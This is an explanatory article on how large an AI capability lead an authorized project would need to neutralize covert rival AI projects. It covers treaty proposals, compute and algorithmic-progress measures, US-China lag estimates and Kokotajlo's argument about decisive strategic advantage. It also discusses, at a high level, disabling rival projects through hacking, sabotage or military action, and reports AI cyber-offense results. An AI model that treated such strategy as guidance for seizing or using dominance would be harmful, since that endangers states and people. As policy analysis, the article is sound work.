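# How large an AI capability lead must be to neutralize covert rival projects

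## Covert AI projects and what it means to neutralize them

A covert AI project is an AI development effort whose backers hide it from those who would stop or restrict it. The idea comes from debates about how governments might control advanced AI. Several proposals would let one or a few authorized projects continue under supervision while everyone else stops or slows down. If someone carries on in secret, the safety of the arrangement depends on how far ahead the authorized projects are and what their operators can do before the hidden one becomes dangerous. Published estimates of the necessary lead range from weeks to years.

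### Where covert projects come from

Covert AI projects could threaten an international agreement to limit AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone can build it safely. Their treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips together outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues list several threats to the treaty,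 including countries that don't sign it and covert state-backed efforts inside countries that do.

Other proposals let authorized AI development continue. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the deal in *AI 2040*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project. Under the deal, American and Chinese companies keep training better systems in monitored data centers, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Every month of covert work narrows a secret rival's gap with the authorized frontier during a complete halt, but the gap can hold or widen if authorized work continues.

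The authority might also be a single dominant state. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this case the US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development everywhere. They think this is unacceptably dangerous, and that its main difficulties include keeping the lead and avoiding war. In that world, a "covert" project may be legal in the country that runs it and kept secret only because a stronger state would stop it.

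*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers covert projects run by established AI companies, rogue academics, and states with good security and secret data centers. Inspectors already know the companies, and Scher expects the academics to progress slowly unless they find a new paradigm. Only the state program, which Scher calls "a secret Manhattan Project", combines large resources with the possibility that nobody outside knows it exists.

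### Compute, algorithms and runaway progress

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Because AI chips differ, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

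*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers to about 1.7 million H100e. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock. So a lot of hardware can get past a government that is trying to stop it. This does not show that one project could hide that much, because the smuggled chips went through many brokers and reselling them is legal inside China.

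Besides better hardware, a project can benefit from algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that let the same computing power produce a more capable system. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four. By then, a result that now requires a training run prohibited by their draft treaty could come from a run small enough to need no approval, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The trend is an average, and a single invention can bring a larger gain. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in computation, or about two years of progress at the average rate.

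An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, making progress much faster. Once AI does most AI research, the supply and speed of human experts no longer limit progress, and each better system speeds up work on the next. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop might produce far more capable systems within months or a couple of years. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), many strategists infer that whoever enters the loop first, even narrowly, will keep pulling further ahead until nobody can catch up.

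That inference is open to doubt, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Scher writes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research. For a covert project, this may be the most important unknown. If experiments need a lot of compute, a project with a small hidden stock of chips stays slow even when AI does its research. If clever software can substitute for experiments, a small project could enter the loop too, and the size of its stock would be a much poorer measure of the danger.

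### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known standard for a winning lead is the decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom applied the idea to rival projects in a passage quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), writing that the first project to reach superintelligence could "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects."

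Later definitions vary in strictness. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require that the holder get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and be able to keep doing so indefinitely. They are not convinced that AI could deliver this. A state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states the hardest of these conditions, which is that the advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

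Neutralizing a covert project means making it unable to do serious harm. In one respect this takes a much smaller lead than overpowering every army and economy on earth, because the opponent is a single project, probably short of chips and staff. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano remarked that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Shutting down one data center would not require an advantage on that scale. But the lead must be larger if the data center belongs to a nuclear-armed state that is willing to fight for it.

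Neutralizing a hidden rival is more demanding in another respect, because a state could dominate every opponent it knows about and still miss a covert project. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A covert project that could never rule the world might still start a pandemic, or lose control of a system that causes a catastrophe on its own. Scher and colleagues hold that superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone. On that view, the authorities have to stop every covert project, because a single one that succeeds may be enough for disaster. People who expect later systems to be controllable, or defenses to be strong, will set a lower standard.

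Another reason to keep the two goals apart is that a government that pursues world domination to be safe from secret projects could give other states a strong reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that leaders who face a rival's AI-enabled "strategic monopoly" may turn to preventive action. Patell and Guest add that the perception of such a threat could be enough, even if the advantage is technically impossible.

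### Finding, outpacing, disabling

Governments can neutralize a hidden rival by finding it and then putting enough outside pressure on its backers that they give it up. The enforcement ladder in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts with this kind of pressure, in the form of diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. Superior AI may help with the search, but the pressure comes from trade, alliances and law, so this approach could work without a capability lead. It fails if investigators don't find the project or if its backers carry on despite the pressure. The search is hard because, as Scher observes, chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips.

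Outpacing leaves the rival running but ensures that defenses are ready to cope with whatever it builds. This requires the authorized project to stay far enough ahead and society to put its discoveries to use fast enough. For example, software vulnerabilities are fixed before the rival's system can find them, and vaccines or air filters are in place before it can design a pathogen. Nobody has to know where the rival is, but some attacks may be much cheaper than any defense against them. Barnett and Scher give biological weapons as an example and are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology in general.

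Disabling a project means stopping it directly, whether or not its owners consent, by breaking into its computers, sabotaging its equipment, or seizing or bombing the site. A lead in AI could matter a great deal here, above all through superior hacking. Amadori and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses threats or military action to stop all other AI programs. To disable a covert project, an attacker must first find it.

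The routes overlap. Sanctions on chip suppliers, for example, exert pressure and also deprive the project of hardware. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, commenter Sebastian Hagen considered what a dominant but benign AI would do about a secret, dangerous one. He thought it could either sabotage the project or contain the resulting system, and argued that with a big enough head start in hardware, it could safely leave containment until after the system's release. Waiting relies on outpacing the project, and it works only if whatever the project produces can still be contained.

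### The timing condition for disabling a rival

Suppose the leader gains the capability it needs today, for example an AI that can break into well-defended data centers, and the covert project will become dangerous L months from now. Three things have to happen in between. Someone has to find the project. The leader has to field the capability, which means turning a system that works in the laboratory into a tested tool that an agency has permission to use. The operation itself then has to run its course. The leader succeeds only if

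time to find + time to field + time to act < L.

A leader with a twelve-month lead finishes with a month to spare if the search takes six months, fielding takes three and the operation takes two. If the search takes eight months instead, the leader finishes a month late, even though its AI is just as superior.

This simplification helps organize the question, but real cases would differ from it in several ways. Intelligence agencies can start searching before the new capability exists, and search and preparation can happen at the same time, in which case the slower of the two determines how long both take. Sabotage may delay a project without ending it, and the leader then faces a new deadline. Danger also doesn't arrive on a single date that everyone can see. A leader who does not know whether a project exists cannot know its L either, and has to plan for the shortest plausible one.

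L also differs from the ordinary idea of a lead as a number of months. A covert project may become dangerous well before it matches the leader, if designing a pathogen takes less ability than penetrating a guarded data center. The project may also match the leader's software but lack the chips to do much with it.

Governments can lengthen L without improving their own AI. Scher and colleagues discuss L as "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement they propose. They concede that because their plan leaves existing chips in place, a violator might move quickly and give others little time to respond. If the world instead dismantled those chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they trust verification and political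 will to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

Outpacing instead requires that, for as long as the rival remains a threat, the defenses in place on any given date can withstand what the rival can do on that date. These are the defenses that hospitals, power companies and governments have installed, which can lag far behind what the leading laboratory knows how to make. Scher and colleagues give computer security as an example. It may eventually be possible to harden all critical infrastructure, but AI systems able to attack it will probably arrive before other AI systems have finished the hardening. A project a year behind could do its damage before that work is complete.

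### Three measures of a lead

Both conditions require a way to measure how far ahead the leader is, and Barnett and Scher list how to measure an American lead among their open research questions. A calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A lead in effective compute is the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, where effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A project leads in capability thresholds when its systems can do a qualitatively new kind of work that its rival's systems cannot yet do, such as AI research without human help.

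## Measuring a lead in months

A lead measured in months is easy to use in the timing condition for disabling a rival, which is itself a sum of months. Most published estimates of leads in months compare American and Chinese AI companies, which sell or publish their models, so outsiders can test them. A covert project would be much harder to measure, and even for these companies, estimates made in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to 18 months.

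### Computing a calendar lead

Nobody can observe a calendar lead in advance, because it depends on how quickly the follower will catch up, so analysts measure past lags instead. They pick a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that combines several, then find when the leader reached a given score and when the follower first matched it. The time between the two dates is the lag. For a follower's newest model, they find when the leader first reached that model's score.

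Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give an example from October 2026. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it lagged by six to seven months.

By October, though, the best closed models had reached 171, 11 points above Z.ai's 160. The lag of six to seven months measures how long ago the leaders were at 160. Z.ai will take that long to reach 171 only if it improves as quickly as the leaders did.

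A follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases something better, so new releases make the number jump. On the general version of the index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 a score of 144.0 and OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 a score of 146.8. A Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, which put it about four months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, also scored between the two American models, at 144.6, but it came out in December, so its lag was about eight months.

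The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a range of six points equals about five months of progress. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be nearly as large as the lag that analysts are trying to measure.

### Estimates of the US-China lag

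From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always held the top score on Epoch AI's index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, arrived at a similar figure by another method. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The calculation comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Every model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

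p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its ability scale, every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

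To measure the gap in ability in months, CAISI plotted models by release date and fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

Bloomberg Intelligence reports a percentage instead. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Chinese models trailed in performance by 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3 percent by October and cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put it at 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure around then was several times larger, so analysts' percentages also disagree.

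People in the industry disagree just as widely. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, thinks China is six to 18 months behind the US and blames a shortage of computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. The lowest estimate, a couple of weeks, came after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It appears in flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which draws on a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months.

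In late November, forecasts instead suggested a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine. Both cited tighter American limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. These forecasts are compatible with Bloomberg Intelligence's record-low gap in October, because a company that loses access to chips in November can still have a good model it trained in the summer. The loss will show up in later models.

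### How 3 percent can be many months

In May 2026, the gap was 9 percent by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure and eight months by CAISI's. Both could be right, because a percentage doesn't measure how long the follower will take to close the gap. Converting the percentage to time requires dividing it by the speed of progress.

If the 3 percent gap of October 2026 were a gap on Epoch AI's general index, where the best American models then scored 169, it would be about 5 points. At 14 points a year, the leaders would have needed a little over four months to gain those points. A 6 percent gap would be about 10 points, or almost nine months.

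The conversion rate from points to months also changes over time. The best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At the older pace, a 5-point lead would have been worth about eight months. Progress has since become faster still. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that pace of 20 points a year, a 5-point lead is worth three months.

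Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. Epoch AI fixed its index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It could just as well have assigned them 30 and 50. Every gap in points and every lag in months would stay the same, but the October leaders would score 69, and a 5-point gap would be 7 percent of their score instead of 3 percent.

Easy tests shrink the gap further, because a leader near 100 percent has no room to pull away. CAISI's scores for two models show how much the choice of tests matters:

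| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Translating programs into another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

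The two models would look equal if the average gave more weight to mathematics contests, but one would look far behind if hacking counted more.

Kimi K3 is an even clearer case. In the same month that K3 prompted talk of a gap of weeks, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The cyber score is more useful than a general average for judging whether a rival can break into a power grid or defend its own data center against a break-in.

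### Unreleased models, tuned models and hidden projects

Outsiders can only test the models that companies let them use. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports a warning from Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that the gap may in fact be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months, leaving out Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. A reply objected that in a race toward AI that improves itself, what matters is the best model a company has internally. The objection is right for neutralizing a covert project, because the leader can use its unreleased models to search, defend and attack. But the rival may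 also have unreleased models, and the leader knows only about its own.

Developers can also make their models look better than they are, by training them toward well-known benchmarks or by reporting only favorable results. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, implied a lag of eight months, six more than DeepSeek's tests did. This comparison does not show whether the difference came from tuning or from a favorable choice of tests, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the scores, and the gap was largest on tasks that DeepSeek had left out of its report.

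A covert project publishes no scores. The US-China lag cannot be used to estimate its lag, because a secret program might have fewer chips and staff than DeepSeek or Z.ai, or its government might be able to draw on the work of several such companies. But a covert project with enough chips to run the best open-weight model is never further behind than that model, because anyone can download it. Epoch AI found that the open-weight lag has averaged four months on the general index since January 2026. AISI estimated in July that the open-weight lag in cyber offense was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

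If an agreement stopped companies from publishing their weights, the models already in circulation would remain available, but the free starting point they provide would stop improving. From then on, a covert project's progress would depend on its own work and on what it could steal. Analysts would also lose their best evidence of how far along such a project might be.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

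Even an accurate measure of a lead in months doesn't establish how many months are enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made an influential attempt to answer this question in 2019. He was writing about decisive strategic advantage, but one use he had in mind for such an advantage was helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects.

Kokotajlo tried to show that a gradual, or "soft", AI takeoff doesn't rule out domination by a single project. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's prediction that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had taken this to mean that no single project could dominate, because progress would be continuous, inventions would spread through trade and theft, and coalitions would balance the leader.

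He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and later designs soon surpassed those ships too. Small countries with advanced technology repeatedly beat much larger empires. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. A lead of about 30 years would therefore have been decisive in the industrial era, although no country had one.

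He then reasoned that if progress runs 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 used to, and if it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years do. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years could therefore be decisive. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he saw no reason why an AI project couldn't have one.

The project would still have to keep its lead, which Britain had failed to do. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs took it abroad. Kokotajlo argued that a single company or government program leaks less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also thought that hoarding ideas would widen a lead, because a project with more ideas can progress faster. He saw at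 least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even in Christiano's gradual scenario.

Readers challenged the historical comparison. One pointed out that Germany's 1939 army, sent back to 1910, would soon run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not supply it. The same reader observed that when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the weapons there dated from the 1980s war, a gap not far from Kokotajlo's 30 years, and that the invasion still ended in political defeat. Another reader objected that the 30-year figure came from countries already among the largest in the world, and that an AI project starting with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would need a much longer lead. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's wealth and population and ruled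 it within three years.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious problem, which he says none of the commenters had caught. He had confused a lead in unshared ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

In his toy model, several projects discover ideas from a large supply, and each project decides whether to share its ideas with all the others or hoard them. Only the discoverer can use a hoarded idea until another project finds it independently. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones.

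Suppose every project hoards all its ideas. The leader has more ideas, so it discovers more, and its lead in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. If each gains 3 meters per second every second, the first car is 13.5 meters ahead when the second starts. Ten seconds later it is more than 100 meters ahead, but the second car still passes every point on the road exactly three seconds after the first.

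Now suppose that only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own laboratory and the rest from public research. In Kokotajlo's image, a strong wind pushes both cars and supplies 90 percent of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply because the wind makes the second car cover that distance much faster.

A lead in time is the leader's stock of private ideas divided by the number of ideas the follower gains in a year. Take a leader with 300 private ideas and a follower that gains 100 a year:

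300 ideas ÷ 100 ideas per year = 3 years

Then AI speeds up research everywhere. The follower now gains 1,000 ideas a year, while the leader's private stock grows to 400:

400 ideas ÷ 1,000 ideas per year = 0.4 years, or about 5 months

The leader has a third more private ideas than before, but its lead has shrunk by more than two and a half years. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 private ideas. This is why Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. In 2019 he had assumed that a project could keep a three-year lead and that the lead would become ten times as valuable.

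The shrinking lead makes the timing condition harder to meet. A government that needs 11 months to find and disable a covert project can easily do so with a three-year lead, but not with a five-month lead unless AI speeds up its work too. AI would probably speed up some steps, such as searching satellite images, but officials would still have to approve the operation, and people and equipment would still have to travel.

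Kokotajlo withdrew his argument but still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive, and that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough of an advantage. One commenter suggested that spying and leaks would speed up less than technology because they depend on people and institutions, so a leader could hoard more ideas before losing them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. Another commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. He answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

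That question is still open, and the answer may differ between tasks. A leader with 400 secret ideas may have weapons or defenses that its rival cannot match, even if the rival will soon have them too. But finding and raiding a hidden site takes days or weeks, so a shorter lead does put the leader at a disadvantage in that task.

The model also suggests that an authorized project can speed up without shortening its lead, as long as the covert project doesn't speed up too. The lead in years is the leader's stock of private ideas divided by the number of ideas the follower gains each year. If the authorized project sped up while the covert one kept gaining 100 ideas a year, a stock of 3,000 private ideas would be worth 30 years. A government could try to keep the covert project from speeding up by keeping important research secret and chips out of its reach. But if most progress remained public,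 or if spies stole it, both projects would speed up together and the lead would shrink.

### Trade and coalitions

Christiano had objected to the 2019 argument on other grounds. In Kokotajlo's model, a project that hoards its ideas can use everyone else's public ideas for free. Christiano replied that companies keep many of their best ideas private and sell access to them. A project that sells nothing has less money to buy other people's technology and computing power, so it falls behind competitors that trade. A project with technology so much better than everyone else's could grow just as well by selling products. The problem gets worse in a fast-growing economy, where an investor who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later.

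Kokotajlo conceded this for the long run but thought a project could survive for several years on outside money. DeepMind, now part of Google, had not yet made a profit, and its parent company kept funding it. A government could go further by taxing the whole AI economy and spending the revenue on one secret project, whose budget would then grow along with everyone else's. A company might also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

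They also disagreed about what drives progress. Kokotajlo emphasized rare, talented people exchanging ideas in person. Christiano expected most progress to come from computing power, energy, data and other software. A project would already need a large share of the world's spending to own more of these than everyone else combined. Christiano thought such a project would resemble a coalition of states more than a company. Kokotajlo answered that the leader only needs to own more of them than any other single project.

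If the rest of the world can pool its technology, a leader has to outdo all of it combined. Kokotajlo doubted that such a coalition could keep its discoveries from the leader, because with so many members, somebody would leak or sell them. Preventing that would take a worldwide embargo, or a few people with tight control over the whole coalition. He added that the second to tenth strongest countries could defeat the strongest today if they united, but that they usually don't. He expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength. Christiano asked why spying should favor the leader, and why a leader that bought technology from others would differ from any other company with trade secrets.

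Their views moved closer together. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. His remaining doubts were about companies and other small groups. An authorized project backed by several governments is therefore the kind of leader both found plausible.

Christiano's point about trade applies to many covert projects. A hidden project can't sell its products openly without attracting attention, and it has to buy chips through intermediaries. Unless a state funds the project, it is in the same position as the hoarder who runs out of money. It can still read whatever the rest of the world publishes, which in Kokotajlo's model shortens the leader's lead.

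### What a number of months can predict

A lead measured in months is most useful for predicting when a known capability will spread. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the lag between closed and downloadable models in cyber offense had stayed broadly the same since July. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with its weights following in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. If the lag stays between four and seven months, defenders who see a new hacking ability in a closed model in January can expect it in downloadable models, without safeguards, between May and August.

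The lag in months is also a poor guide to what the follower will be able to do when it reaches the leader's current level. From July to December the lag hardly changed, but the best downloadable models became much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 was more than six months behind the leaders when researchers at Epoch AI had it attack six versions of Firefox. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

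Months also become an unreliable measure when the pace of research changes, as it would in an intelligence explosion. A target such as Anthropic's 12 to 24 months could be a comfortable lead while progress is steady but unattainable after a tenfold speedup. To tell how long a lead will last, a government needs to know how fast the follower can move. If the follower publishes nothing, the best available clues are its chips and the quality of its methods, which together make up its effective compute.

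## Measuring a lead in effective compute

Suppose an authorized project trains its AI with ten times as many operations as a covert project, and the authorized project's algorithms need half as many operations to get the same result. Its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is then 20 times the covert project's. This multiple depends only on what the two projects have today, so calculating it doesn't require predicting how fast the covert project will progress. It is hard to measure, though, because outsiders can count a project's chips but can't measure the efficiency of its algorithms in the same way.

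### Estimating hardware and algorithms

Analysts estimate the physical compute used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip completes per second, and the length of the training run. If 10,000 chips each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a 100-day run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI trend in which training compute for frontier models grew 4.5-fold a year.

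Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the required compute halves. One way to track it is to estimate how much compute it would take to match an old model today. By the paper's figures, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

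Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They described a model's capability C as

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models of the same generation share their algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can use that gain to reach the same score with less compute, and the saving is

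e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a fourfold annual reduction and the LLaMA 3.1 models a 20-fold reduction, and the full range runs from no reduction to 50-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They removed techniques from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, at several sizes. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. An older estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. A forum reply titled *I believe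 open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the researchers removed only six techniques, while recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others.

Most of these estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years.

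| Estimate | What the models had to match | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A general capability score | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's skill at predicting text | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Skill at predicting text, at the typical scale of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, at small scale | 1.9× |

Much of the disagreement comes from the middle column. Since 2024, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. This raises capability scores without making the model better at predicting text, so a measure based on text prediction captures none of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase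 in compute in the earlier stage of training.

### Converting between months and multiples

If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a lead of m months is equal to a multiple of

g^(m/12)

Multiplying the yearly growth in hardware by the yearly gain in algorithms gives g. Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold gain and the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute they cite give a g of about 9. Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain and the 4.5-fold compute trend give 27. A value of 10 is therefore a reasonable round number for recent years, though toward the low end of this range. A value of 100 would require much faster progress, for example if AI took over much of the research.

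| Lead in months | Multiple if g = 10 | Multiple if g = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 6 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 12 | 10× | 100× |
| 24 | 100× | 10,000× |

A lead of a given multiple amounts to less time when growth is faster. A tenfold lead equals a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only six months if it grows 100-fold. Even without a speedup, uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress makes the length of a lead uncertain. With hardware growing 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold lead equals anywhere from five to 18 months across Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress.

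Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries had equally good algorithms and used their chips the same way, that advantage would amount to a lead of a little over 12 months at g = 10. A 24-month lead would require 100 times as much effective compute, so American algorithms would also have to be about nine times as efficient as China's. At g = 100, the same advantage in chips would give a lead of only about six months.

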